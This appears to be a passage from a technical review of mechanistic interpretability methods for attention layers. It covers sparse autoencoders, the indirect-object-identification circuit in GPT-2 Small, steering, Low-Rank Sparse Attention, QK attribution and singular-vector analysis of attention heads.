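The first measure of how many layers a feature spans uses the length of its decoder vector for each layer. It is 1 if the feature involves only one layer and 8 if it involves all eight equally. The second measure replaces these lengths with the relative change in the feature's activation when one layer's input is set to zero. In Pythia-410M, the average spread was above 7 by decoder length but only about 2 by the zeroing test.

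We would expect this gap if the layers are correlated. If all eight layers contain the same information, the encoder can detect a feature from one or two of them and the decoder can still reconstruct the rest. Demou and colleagues also tied the weights for different layers together and randomly hid some layers from the encoder during training. This doubled the second measure, so the number of layers a feature seems to depend on is partly due to how the dictionary is trained. The experiments used the residual stream, but the same warning applies to decoder slices for heads.

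### Heads and random groups in a vision transformer

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) checked whether heads are natural units, a question not covered by the comparisons so far. They studied ViT-B, an image-classification transformer with 12 heads per layer.

For each image, they estimated how much every number in the concatenated z contributed to the model's top prediction. They used integrated gradients, which adds up the sensitivity of the output as the input changes step by step from a baseline to the real image. They then summed the contributions within each head and measured how concentrated the 12 totals were, using the Hoyer index:

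index = (√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1)

Here n is the number of heads, L1 is the sum of the absolute values of the totals, and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares. The index is 0 if all heads contribute equally and 1 if only one contributes. For four heads with totals of 3, 1, 0 and 0, it is about 0.74.

As a baseline, Melander and colleagues assigned the numbers in z to 12 groups at random. The real heads were only slightly more concentrated than the random groups, a difference well within the variation between images. Individual numbers in z were much more concentrated than whole heads. They conclude that the heads are minimally specialised and that the important dimensions are scattered across them.

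The baseline is a good idea, but the index measures only one kind of specialisation. Suppose one head handles colour, another shape and another texture, and the prediction for every image depends equally on all three. The index would be 0 even though each head has a different function. The test therefore shows only that no small set of heads dominates a given prediction, which is a weaker claim than that the heads are not specialised.

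It also doesn't transfer easily to language models. One of eight heads accounts for nearly all of the "board" feature's DFA, and a random eighth of the dimensions would be very unlikely to do that. To see whether "board" is typical, researchers could apply the same baseline to every feature of an attention SAE by dividing z into random groups and checking how often one group dominates.

### What this means for reading one head

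Anthropic's researchers warned in 2023 that a circuit in superposition can mislead someone who sees only part of it. Suppose the five outputs in the five-unit example are words. When unit 2 is active, the two heads together promote word 2, but the logit lens applied to head 1 ranks word 1 highest. The lens translates the head's output correctly, but the reader still gets the wrong idea of what the layer is doing.

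Training a lens for each head wouldn't solve this. Head 1 writes the same vector whether unit 2 or unit 5 is active, while head 2 writes opposite vectors in the two cases. Any lens applied only to head 1 therefore gives the same list of words in both cases, although the right words are different. Adding the two heads' outputs before decoding them gives the right word each time.

Real heads may rarely be this entangled, but they seem to share features often. When He and colleagues decomposed Pythia-160M's attention layers, they found that about half of the units draw on two or more heads.

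DFA gives a rough check on whether a single head's reading is likely to be complete. When one head provides nearly all of a feature's activation, as with "board", that head's output should contain nearly all of the relevant information. The feature for questions that begin with "Which" draws on at least three heads, so a word list from any one of them may show only a fragment of the feature, mixed with whatever else that head writes.

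## Do the features play a causal part in the model's behaviour?

DFA identifies what activates a feature, and W_U gives a rough idea of which words the feature promotes. To find out whether later layers use the feature, a researcher has to change it and measure the effect on the model's output. Kissane and colleagues did this most thoroughly for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence such as "When John and Mary went shopping, John handed the milk to" with "Mary".

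### The circuit and its unexplained signal

Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 Small solves this task in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023). They measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name ("Mary") minus the logit of the repeated name ("John"). The circuit they describe has three main stages:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that the name has appeared before. They write a token signal, which identifies the name, and a positional signal, which points to its earlier appearance.
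2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) copy both signals to the last word, "to".
3. Name mover heads attend from "to" back to the names. The two signals turn their attention away from "John", so they mostly attend to "Mary" and copy it.

Wang's team could not determine what the positional signal encodes. It might encode the position of the first "John" in the text, the distance between the two mentions of John, or whether he was the first or second person named.

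### Three features that depend on "and"

Kissane and colleagues looked for the signal in layer 5, which contains induction heads. They replaced the layer's concatenated z with its SAE features plus the error term, then set one feature at a time to zero. Hundreds of features were active at the second "John" on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when zeroed. Removing the error term had a minor effect by comparison.

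According to their dashboards, all three features activate on repeated tokens, depending on the token's earlier position relative to "and". Two of them activate on a token that previously came before "and", and they matter in prompts like "John and Mary … John". The third activates on a token that previously came after "and", and it matters in prompts like "Mary and John … John". This suggested that the positional signal is whether the repeated name came before or after "and".

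When the researchers changed only what the S-inhibition heads' value vectors received from layer 5, the route the known circuit predicts, the same three features stood out. The features with the largest effects in layers 3 and 6 also depended on "and", although the researchers had not searched for that property. They mention that Ge and colleagues found similar features on the same task.

The researchers could not follow the signal through the whole circuit with SAEs. Reconstructing any one of layers 1 to 6 left the logit difference roughly normal, but the SAEs for layer 0 and for layers 7 to 11, where the S-inhibition and name mover heads are, distorted the model's predictions. They suspect that late layers need a separate feature for each name, and that most of these features are too rare for the SAE to learn.

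### A check without the SAE

To test the hypothesis, Kissane and colleagues replaced every name in the prompts with a random one, added filler such as "It was a nice day" at the start, and added more filler between the two mentions of the repeated name. These changes remove the token signal and the information carried by absolute positions and the distance between the mentions, but keep the order of the names around "and".

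They then ran the model on the original prompts, but took the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second mention from the altered prompts. They scored the result against setting those outputs to zero:

share recovered = (logit difference after the swap − logit difference with zeros) ÷ (normal logit difference − logit difference with zeros)

If the logit difference is normally 3.5 and falls to 1.5 with zeros, a swap that leaves it at 2.5 recovers 50%.

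The outputs from the heavily altered prompts recovered 93%. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced only the word "and" in the prompt. The table gives the share recovered for each replacement.

| Replacement for "and" | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| plus | 67.8% |
| with | 46.9% |
| alongside | 43.6% |
| comma | 34.5% |
| besides | 33.2% |
| including | 28.9% |

The hypothesis came from the SAE, and the main evidence for it comes from the swaps. The swaps don't use an SAE, so a flawed dictionary can't have produced their results, but they also don't test the three features. They show that the outputs of layers 5 and 6 depend on "and" in a way that matters for the task. The evidence that these particular directions carry the information comes from setting them to zero. Swapping only the three features between prompts, and leaving the rest of the layer's output alone, would test whether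 they account for the effect of the original swaps.

### Other explanations for the drop

The results rule out the main rival hypothesis as a full explanation. It held that the signal encodes which name comes second in the sentence, whatever word joins the names. That would explain the 93% recovery, because the altered prompts keep the names in the same order. But replacing "and" with "alongside" also keeps the order, so under this hypothesis recovery should be near 100% there too, and it was 43.6%. The model could still use both the order of the names and the word that joins them.

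It is hard to say how much of the signal depends on "and", because zeroing the layers' outputs removes their constant part as well as the positional signal. If inserting the layers' average outputs in the example above gave a logit difference of 2.3, a swap that completely destroyed the positional signal would still recover 40%. The "alongside" result would then mean that almost all of the signal depends on "and". If the average outputs recovered nothing, the same result would mean that nearly half of the signal survives the change.

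Unusual wording could also disturb the heads even if the model doesn't represent "and" specifically. The differences between the replacements count somewhat against this. "John plus Mary went shopping" is an odd sentence, yet "plus" recovers the most, presumably because its meaning is closest to "and". Six words aren't enough to settle the question. Replacing a different word, such as "went", with an equally surprising one would be a useful control.

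The features might also have a simpler description. In "John and Mary … John", an induction head at the second "John" attends to the word that followed the first, which is "and". The two features for these prompts may be ordinary induction features that predict "and", which the S-inhibition heads have learned to use as a signal of order. In that case, the features should raise the logit of "and". They would be just as causal, but they would represent something different. This explanation doesn't account for the feature for names that came after "and".

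Kissane and colleagues also studied how the signal affects a name mover head, following one path from layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to name mover head 9.9. They split the path's contribution to the attention score between "to" and the second name into pairs of features. The pairs lower the score when the second name is John, as the known circuit predicts, but raise it when the second name is Mary. So the S-inhibition head partly works by directing attention to the correct name, which the original description had missed. Eight pairs explain 62% of the variation in these contributions over 100 prompts, while all pairs that include an error term explain about 15%.

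### Comparison with supervised dictionaries

Setting a feature to zero only shows that the model does worse without it. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) applies a harder test to the same task and model. It tests whether a researcher can use a dictionary to change one fact in an activation, such as the name of the indirect object, without changing the rest.

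They worked with individual heads instead of whole layers, decomposing the queries, keys, value vectors and z of the 26 heads in the circuit. As a benchmark, they built a dictionary from labelled prompts, using three attributes: the indirect object, the subject, and which of the two came first. The feature for an attribute value is the average activation over prompts with that value, minus the average over all prompts.

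Suppose the overall average is (1, 1), the average for prompts where Mary is the indirect object is (3, 1), and the average for Anna is (1, 4). The feature for Mary is then (2, 0) and the feature for Anna is (0, 3). Subtracting the Mary feature from the activation (3.5, 1.2) and adding the Anna feature changes Mary to Anna and gives (1.5, 4.2).

The correct result of an edit is what the model predicts when given the activation from a real prompt that differs only in the edited attribute. For SAE edits, a search algorithm chose, separately for each prompt, which features to remove from the original activation and which to add from the other prompt's activation. The search didn't require knowing what the features meant.

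| Dictionary | Training data | Result of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 20,000 labelled IOI prompts | Over 80% agreement with the correct result when swapping one feature for another |
| Task SAE | 20,000 unlabelled IOI prompts | With 2 to 6 features, can change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object |
| General SAE | 250 million activations from web text | Often needs 32 or more features |
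| Task SAE with fixed random directions | IOI prompts | About as good as the general SAE |

The table leaves out edits to the subject, which are hard to judge because the model's prediction often matched the correct result without any edit.

The general SAEs did poorly. Most of them had only 2 to 12 active features on ordinary text, so changing 32 features can replace the whole reconstruction, and the successful edits often removed nearly all of it. The comparison with random directions is slightly unfair to the general SAEs, because the random version still learned from IOI prompts how strongly to activate each direction. Even so, ordinary task SAEs did much better than the random version, so the test can detect a useful dictionary.

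These SAEs failed even though their features were meaningful. Makelov and colleagues found many features that closely matched properties such as "the indirect object is Mary", and the features of each head fit the role that Wang's team had given it. In task SAEs, removing the features that clearly matched such a property often did much of the damage of removing all the task information. A feature can match a property well even though the activation also represents that property in other features or in the error term, and an edit has to change all of them.

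Two faults in the task SAEs help to explain the gap, one of which the researchers call feature occlusion. The queries of name mover head 10.0 contain both names, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Over a wide range of settings, though, the SAEs learned features for many indirect objects but few subjects. The supervised features for indirect objects are slightly longer than those for subjects, so leaving them out increases reconstruction error more. When the researchers shrank the indirect object features in the activations, the SAE learned features for more subjects.

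The other fault is over-splitting, where an SAE uses many features for something simple. The order of the names has only two possible values, but the SAEs often represented it with ten or more features, each active on a small set of prompts with nothing obvious in common. Different random starting weights and different training data gave similar features, so this isn't just overfitting. In a toy model with two clusters of points, an SAE with enough randomly placed features had a lower training loss than an ideal SAE with one feature per cluster, even with unlimited data. More data or better optimisation would not solve this, because the training objective itself favours over-splitting.

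Makelov and colleagues did not tune their SAEs exhaustively and judged them by human-chosen attributes. Their search also minimised the distance to the target activation without accounting for the effect on the model, so it would be slow to pick a small feature with a large effect.

The results of Makelov and colleagues are compatible with those of Kissane and colleagues, whose SAEs covered whole layers and who removed features without trying to rewrite anything. GPT-2 Small's average logit difference was about 3.3 on Makelov and colleagues' prompts. If it was similar on Kissane and colleagues' prompts, a feature that only just passed the threshold of 0.2 accounted for about 6% of the total. The three features help cause the behaviour, but there is no evidence that they contain the whole positional signal.

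The benchmark *MIB* (2025) also examines this signal in the outputs of four S-inhibition heads. It predicts how the logit difference should change if only the positional signal or only the token signal came from another prompt. It then takes the part of the heads' outputs that each method selected for that signal, replaces it with the same part from the other prompt, and measures the squared error of the prediction.

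| Part of the output swapped | Error, positional signal | Error, token signal |
|---|---|---|
| Directions learned with supervision | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Selected coordinates | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| Selected principal components | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| Whole heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |

The benchmark has no SAE result for this task, but SAE features would have to do very well to beat plain coordinates on the positional signal. On other tasks, which use the residual stream, SAE features generally did no better than plain coordinates. For example, *MIB* tried to change which answer position Gemma 2 chose in multiple-choice questions. Swapping selected SAE features had the predicted effect 51% of the time, averaged over layers and test sets, compared with 63% for selected coordinates. *MIB* selected the features using labelled examples, so poor feature labels can't explain the difference.

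### Attention features in larger circuits

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, used attention-output features in Gemma-2B. They gave the model lists such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", from which it has to infer the task. They built circuits out of features from residual stream SAEs, attention-output SAEs and transcoders, and measured how much of the model's performance survives when only the circuit remains:

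faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score with nothing) ÷ (score of the full model − score with nothing)

Circuits of 500 nodes, where a node is one feature on one type of token, had an average faithfulness of 0.6. Performance on a task collapsed only after the researchers removed several hundred features. But when they removed a task's most important features until its faithfulness fell to 0.3, the other tasks that got worse were mostly closely related ones, such as other kinds of translation.

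The circuits contain task-detection features, which activate on a completed answer such as "cold", and task-execution features, which activate on the arrow before the next answer. Removing the detection features weakened the matching execution features. The researchers held the attention patterns fixed, so the effect must have passed through what the heads write, not through a change in where they attend. This is good causal evidence about the attention layers but weaker evidence about their SAE features, because Kharlapenko and colleagues removed features of all three kinds together and did not compare the circuits with ones made of whole heads.

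*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses attention features in a newer model but tests them even less. It examines how a Gemma 3 model detects a concept that researchers have added to its activations, and uses the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs to attribute part of the detection to attention layers 39 and 61. The total attribution for each layer includes the reconstruction error as well as every feature, so it would probably be much the same without an SAE.

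Removing features also requires good controls, as recent work on whole heads shows. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares a naive method of removing a head from GPT-2 Small during a copying task with a corrected method, which removes the head's output before the projection by W_O. The correlation between the two methods' results was only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had none in common.

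With the corrected method, the top five heads had much larger effects on new examples than random heads or heads from the same layers did. It remained unclear whether those effects were specific to copying, because the model already scored 0% on the comparison task, arithmetic, and removing a head could not lower its accuracy. Tests of features also need new examples, random features of similar strength, and a second task that the model can do.

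### Attribution graphs

A feature can be causally relevant and still give a researcher little information. Jermyn and colleagues found this when they added attention-output features to attribution graphs, which show how features contribute to one another and to the model's answer on a single prompt. Their graphs already used cross-layer transcoders, which replace the MLPs of all layers with features. In such a graph, the connection between two features at different tokens sums every path through every attention head, so it doesn't show which layer moved the information.

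Attention-output features split these connections into steps. The graph then shows each step's layer and position, with examples of text that activate its feature. The researchers found this "moderately useful" but less helpful than they had expected. The added features often resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess from it. Sharing features across layers simplified the graphs somewhat. The researchers gave no measurements of usefulness.

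The disappointment makes sense if heads mostly copy information between tokens. If a graph has a feature for "board" at one token and a feature for predicting "board" at a later one, a reader can guess what attention carried between them. The IOI signal was harder to guess. Wang's team had studied the circuit closely without guessing that it depended on "and". Attention features may be most useful when researchers know which heads matter but not what those heads pass on.

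### Steering with attention features

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change what it writes. Published results conflict on how useful SAE features are for this. *AxBench* (2025) reports that simple baselines outperform SAEs, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAEs can do better than such baselines.

The choice of features explains some of the confusion. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) gives each feature two scores. The input score is high if the feature activates on the words that the logit lens shows for it, and the output score is high if the feature makes the model produce those words. Features with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective even when they seemed relevant to the concept.

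Researchers at Anthropic found a similar problem in May 2026, using cross-layer transcoder features. Two features activated on text about the colour green and promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the model's answer about the colour of grass from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other did not change it. The second feature mattered for colour codes in programming.

The same researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked a language model to rank the features by how likely they were to have an effect, and scored the position of the feature that did, from 0 for first to 1 for last. When the language model was given the text that activated each feature and the words the feature promoted, the score was 0.446, hardly better than the 0.5 expected from random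 guessing. Adding the later features that each one connects to improved the score to 0.355. Dashboards of the kind Kissane and colleagues used for the "and" features are therefore weak evidence of what a feature does, which makes their experiments with altered prompts more important.

None of these steering results concern attention-output SAEs. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) comes closer, and finds that features of the queries in middle layers work best. But queries affect where a head attends, so these edits act on a different part of the computation from the attention output. Nobody seems to have published a comparison between steering with attention-output features and simpler baselines.

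In most models, strengthening feature i of an attention SAE adds a multiple of W_O dᵢ to the residual stream, so the edit differs from ordinary steering only in the direction it uses. One could easily compare that direction with a residual stream feature from the same layer, with the difference between the layer's average outputs on texts with and without the concept, and with a random direction of the same length.

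## What these decompositions leave out: why a head attends where it does

Sparse autoencoders and lenses describe what a head moved and take its attention pattern as given. An SAE on z or on the attention output receives the sum after the head has applied its attention weights, as does a lens. An SAE on value vectors doesn't use the weights. DFA includes them, but only as measured numbers, and doesn't explain their size.

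Suppose two models both answer "B" to a multiple-choice question. In one model, a head attends to the correct option, while in the other, a head always attends to the second option. Both heads copy "B" to the end of the text, so an SAE would find a "say B" feature in both models and a lens would list "B" for both heads.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in attribution graphs of Claude Haiku 3.5. When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph had a strong edge from the letter "B" beside 1945 to the answer "B". That edge is correct, but it doesn't show how the model picked that option, which is the interesting part of the computation.

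Like recursive DFA, these graphs freeze the attention patterns to keep the effects of features linear. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) still freezes them, and notes that the direct effects are exact but omit any influence a feature has on the patterns.

### Copying a line break after matching a rhyme

Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that shows how much these decompositions can leave out. In a poem, the head attends from "gleam", at the end of a line, to the line break that followed "dream". The word "gleam" had not appeared earlier, so this can't be ordinary induction. Splitting the attention score and the output into contributions from features gave the following comparison, where X and Y stand for any tokens.

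| | Literal induction | The rhyming head |
|---|---|---|
| Query feature | Current token is X | "-ea" sound at the end of a line |
| Key feature | Token after X | Line break after an "ee" sound |
| Value feature | Current token is Y | Current token is a line break |
| Output feature | Say Y | Say a line break |

The OV circuit copies a token the same way a literal induction head does. Only the QK circuit is unusual, because it matches sounds instead of words. An SAE trained on this head's output would probably have a feature for predicting a line break, and DFA would trace it to an earlier line break. Someone reading the dashboard would see copying, and would discover the rhyme only if they noticed which words came before the line breaks.

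Luger and colleagues found other induction heads that match opposites, words across languages, or the first items of two lists. The answer-selection head described earlier also has a simple OV circuit that copies and a QK circuit that does the complicated computation.

### Can "what moves" and "where from" be studied apart?

Listing the information a layer moves and its attention patterns separately, then combining the lists, works if the layer sends all kinds of information along the same few routes. But the information and the patterns may be coupled, even though the two circuits use different matrices. For example, if surnames travel only along one pattern and verbs only along another, separate lists would miss this.

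Jermyn and colleagues tested this with their multitoken transcoders (MTCs), which jointly learn what a feature represents and how heads carry it. If the two are coupled, features learned this way should be better than features learned without information about attention. In the first comparison, they took features from an ordinary SAE and moved each one through the single head that carried it most in the given text. The MTC features looked somewhat cleaner, which they counted as weak evidence of coupling.

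In the second comparison, the researchers alternated between two training steps on the same text. One trained an SAE, and the other trained a second decoder to move each SAE feature through one head, without changing the encoder. The control was an MTC that also had to use one head per feature but could adapt its encoder to this task. The SAE's features were much harder to interpret once moved this way, and often attended broadly or mixed unrelated things. Their reconstructions were somewhat better than the control's when very few features were active, and similar or substantially worse otherwise. The researchers concluded that the two conditions are "likely coupled".

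The evidence is fairly weak. The results are preliminary, and the researchers judged interpretability by their own inspection. The first comparison also let the MTC combine heads while restricting the SAE to one, so the MTC's advantage could come from features spread over several heads. The second comparison removes that difference, but the SAE still has to represent everything in the residual stream, including information that no head in the layer moves, which the MTC can ignore. The MTC could therefore do better even if every kind of information travelled along the same routes. Training the SAE on value vectors, which contain only what the heads can move, could control for this.

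Where a head attends and whether a feature is active can depend on different properties of the source token. Friedman and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active when the previous token is an adjective. The head chooses the token by its position, while the word's meaning determines whether the feature is active. But their method for describing features assumes for simplicity that the same source features determine both.

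In Bushnaq and colleagues' four-layer model, one pair of query and key pieces directs attention to recent tokens in most heads of its layer, not just in the previous-token head. The OV circuits of those heads mostly read from different parts of the residual stream, overlapping about as much as random matrices would, or slightly less. Several heads therefore seem to share one rule for where to attend while moving different information. The researchers call the differences in overlap very weak, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

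### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

He and colleagues designed a replacement for the attention layer that learns both parts together. Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) is a layer with thousands of small heads, called units here to distinguish them from the model's own heads. It works as follows:

1. Each unit computes queries and keys from the residual stream and turns them into an attention pattern, as an ordinary head does.
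2. The unit reads a single number from each source token, the dot product of the residual stream there with a learned vector w_v.
3. It averages these numbers using its attention weights. The result, z, is a single number too.
4. At each position, Lorsa keeps the K units with the largest z and sets the others to zero.
5. Each remaining unit adds z times its own output direction, w_o, to the layer's output.

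For a unit h at destination t,

zₕ(t) = sum over source tokens j of aₕ(t, j) × (w_vₕ · xⱼ)

Lorsa output at t = sum over the K largest units of zₕ(t) × w_oₕ

Suppose a unit reads 3 from token A and −1 from token B, and attends to them with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Then z is 2.4 − 0.2 = 2.2, and the unit adds 2.2 × w_o. Training minimises the squared difference between Lorsa's output and the real attention output.

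He and colleagues trained about 6,000 units for each layer of Pythia-160M, which has 12 heads per layer, with 64 units active per token. For each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 heads per layer, they trained about 32,000 units, with 128 active per token. Giving every unit its own queries and keys would have taken too many parameters, so units share them in groups of 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama. Each layer therefore has 96 different attention patterns in Pythia and 256 in Llama. A group closely resembles one ordinary head whose output directions can switch on and off separately.

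Lorsa's activations and output directions correspond closely to those of an SAE, but the two methods compute the activations differently.

| | SAE on attention outputs | Lorsa |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The layer's output at one position | The residual stream before the layer, at every position up to the destination |
| Training target | The same vector as the input | The layer's output |
| Activation | One dot product, then a ReLU or TopK | An attention-weighted sum of dot products, then TopK |
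| Attention pattern | The model's own, already applied | Learned, and shared within a group |
| Contribution of a source token | A sum over all the model's heads | One attention weight times one number |
| What an active entry adds | Its activation times a fixed direction | Its activation times a fixed direction |

The fifth row matters most for explaining attention. Several heads' attention patterns can contribute to one SAE feature, whereas a Lorsa unit has a single pattern, so a researcher can ask which features in the unit's queries and keys produced that pattern.

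One unit in Pythia-160M predicts "you" by induction. Its query side responds to features for the current token, such as "thank" or "with". Its key side responds to features for "the previous token was 'thank'" and "the current token is 'you'". The unit then reads "you" and promotes it. The "you" feature thus affects both where the unit attends and what it moves, much as the coupling hypothesis predicts.

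Other units in Llama-3.1-8B each handle part of an arithmetic problem. For "36+62=", three units carry the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 satisfies all three. The 2026 conference version by He and colleagues adds induction units that match characters instead of whole tokens.

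### How good are Lorsa's units?

He et al. used GPT-4o to compare Lorsa's units with the features of SAEs of the same size. GPT-4o explained each unit or feature from its eight strongest examples, then used the explanation to predict values on four more strong examples and four random ones. The researchers ran one test on activations and another on the contributions of source tokens, in each of Pythia-160M's 12 layers. Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 of the 24 comparisons and lower in 3, and the other 15 were ties.

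This result supports parity, as He and colleagues say, but it isn't evidence of an advantage. If each of the nine significant results were equally likely to favour either method, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 would occur about half the time. The tests also don't cover what Lorsa adds. A source token's contribution combines its attention weight with the number read from it, so GPT-4o could predict the contribution correctly without information about why the unit attended to that token.

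The paper's main text reports that about 25% of units are spread over several of the model's heads. The appendix counts how many heads are needed to account for more than 90% of each unit. About half of the units need one head, a quarter need two, an eighth need three and an eighth need more. By that count, about half of the units are spread over several heads, and 25% is the share that needs three or more.

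Both figures depend on the 90% threshold, since a unit that gets 85% of its output from one head counts as spread over two. They also don't distinguish redundant heads from heads that need each other. The "you" unit draws almost equally on two heads that both perform induction, so those heads could be redundant. Luger and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they still had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model.

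Lorsa has several drawbacks. It uses eight times as many parameters as the attention layer it replaces, and most of its units are inactive, a problem the researchers' attention SAEs share. Its error is generally higher than an SAE's, which is unsurprising because an SAE receives the vector it must reproduce, while Lorsa must predict it. Splitting the output into single directions also breaks up behaviours that may belong together. For example, copying by induction becomes one unit for "you", another for last names and so on.

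Lorsa's attention patterns may also differ from the model's. When He and colleagues fixed Lorsa's query and key weights to the model's original ones, the share of variance left unexplained rose from 11.3% to 12.4%. They infer that Lorsa learns something the original weights lack. The difference is small, so the original patterns account for most of Lorsa's accuracy, but an explanation of a Lorsa pattern is still only a hypothesis about the model. One could test it by removing the features that drive a unit's pattern and checking whether the model's own heads stop attending to the same token.

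The group has since combined Lorsa with transcoders, so a graph can include both attention and MLP features. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B and lists the query and key features that contribute most to each unit's attention. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* dates the release to April 2026.

### Attention scores as sums over pairs of features

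Kamath and colleagues explain the model's own attention scores instead of learning new ones. A score is the dot product of a query and a key, and both are linear functions of the residual stream. If SAEs have already split the stream into features at both positions, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

score = sum over query features p and key features q of fₚ × f_q × (dₚᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_q) + terms with offsets and errors

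Here fₚ and dₚ are the activation and direction of feature p at the destination, and f_q and d_q are those of feature q at the source. Dividing by the square root of the head's dimension rescales every term equally. Kamath and colleagues call this decomposition QK attribution.

In a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later says "Aunt Mary", Claude Haiku 3.5 predicts "Sue". Two feature matches direct its attention from the second "Mary" to "Sue". A query feature for "Mary" pairs with a key feature for "token after 'Mary'", and features for names of aunts and uncles pair with each other. Suppose the first pair has activations of 2 and 1 and a weight of 1.5, and the second has activations of 1 and 3 and a weight of 1. Multiplying each pair's activations and weight shows that each adds 3 to the attention score. The researchers found that cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or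 uncle", contributed little.

They then tested such explanations by changing features only in the inputs to selected heads' QK circuits. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the model normally predicts "Sally". When they removed the features for names of aunts and uncles from the keys at "Sally", it predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to edit 3% to 10% of the model's heads, apparently because later heads compensated. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, editing fewer than half as many heads was enough.

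In the most useful example, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Features on "banana" fed into the answer in both cases, and the differences between those features didn't explain the different answers. The two cases differed in which heads carried the information. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and its OV circuits write features for a plausible property. Another set attends to "banana" when the colour doesn't fit and writes features for a discordant statement.

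The QK attributions showed why. The pairing of yellow with banana raised the first set's scores and lowered the second's, and the pairing of red with banana did the opposite. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries changed both sets' attention and flipped the answer to "No". An SAE on the attention output could find the feature for a discordant statement, and DFA could trace it to "banana", but neither would reveal that the head had compared the two words.

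Attention can also depend on a feature that isn't apparent from the source token. Luger and colleagues studied a head that avoids matching a country with its own cities. They wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities as being in a given country when one was actually foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. In ordinary text, however, the same head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". QK attribution revealed a feature for Zambia at "a". An earlier head had copied this feature there from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08.

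### What QK attribution costs

QK attribution explains the score for one token, but the head's behaviour depends on how that score compares with the scores of other tokens. Suppose a query feature interacts with the constant part of every key and adds 4 to every score, and one pair of features adds 1 to the score of the first of two tokens. The scores are 5 and 4, so the attention weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. Scores of 1 and 0 would give the same weights, so the largest term in the attribution has no effect on them. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for every token, but they still have to look for important competition between tokens by hand.

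The list can also be long. With 50 active features at each position, every head has 2,500 feature pairs for each pair of tokens. The method needs an SAE on the residual stream at each layer, and its explanations are only as complete as those SAEs. In the World War II example, error terms prevented the researchers from fully tracing how the model had recognised 1945 as the correct answer.

The rules of Friedman and colleagues are meant to hold across many prompts, whereas a list of pairs describes only one. They take an SAE feature of one head in GPT-2 Small and search for pairs of input features that both attract the head's attention and activate the output feature. For example, "if" followed later by "then" explains most of the strong activations of one first-layer feature. About 100 such pairs describe most features well, though the approximation gets worse in later layers. Some features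 also follow counting rules, where the outcome depends on whether one pattern occurs more often than another. The tests used each feature's 100 strongest activations as positive examples, so the rules may do worse on weak ones.

### Singular vectors as candidate features

It may be possible to find the relevant directions without training a dictionary. A singular value decomposition splits a head's QK matrix into pairs of directions, one for queries (uₖ) and one for keys (vₖ), each with a strength σₖ. The directions within each set are perpendicular. The attention score between a destination vector r and a source vector s becomes

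score = sum over k of (r · uₖ) × σₖ × (vₖ · s)

For a head with 64-dimensional queries, the decomposition has at most 64 terms, compared with thousands of feature pairs. But it helps interpretation only if its directions match features the model uses.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, investigate when this happens. They added an attention head to a toy network of the kind used to study superposition, with 20 features in 10 dimensions. The head had to attend when one particular feature was present at the destination and another at the source. After training, its matrix had a single large singular value, and the corresponding singular vectors pointed along those features. These two features had also become perpendicular to all the others.

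A theorem explains the first result. If the head only needs to detect one pair of features, and all the features together are spread evenly in all directions, the trained matrix has one pair of singular vectors, which match the features exactly. If the spread is uneven, the match is approximate. In a larger toy network, all 20 pairs of features aligned with singular vectors.

The researchers had given those 20 pairs steadily declining importance. If two pairs were instead equally important, their singular values would be equal, and any rotation of the two directions would be an equally valid decomposition. The singular vectors would then identify the plane containing the features but not the features themselves. Another problem arises when a head has more features of interest than dimensions, because it can't have more perpendicular directions than dimensions. In the toy network, some features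 then shared directions, although most singular vectors still matched a feature.

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of the theory. If singular vectors match features, and only a few relevant features are present, only a few terms should account for the head's attention to a token. They measured this with the token's score minus the average score of the other tokens, which removes the shared terms that distort QK attribution. For heads involved in the name-prediction task, one to four singular vectors were typically enough in Pythia-160M, and the numbers in GPT-2 were mostly small too.

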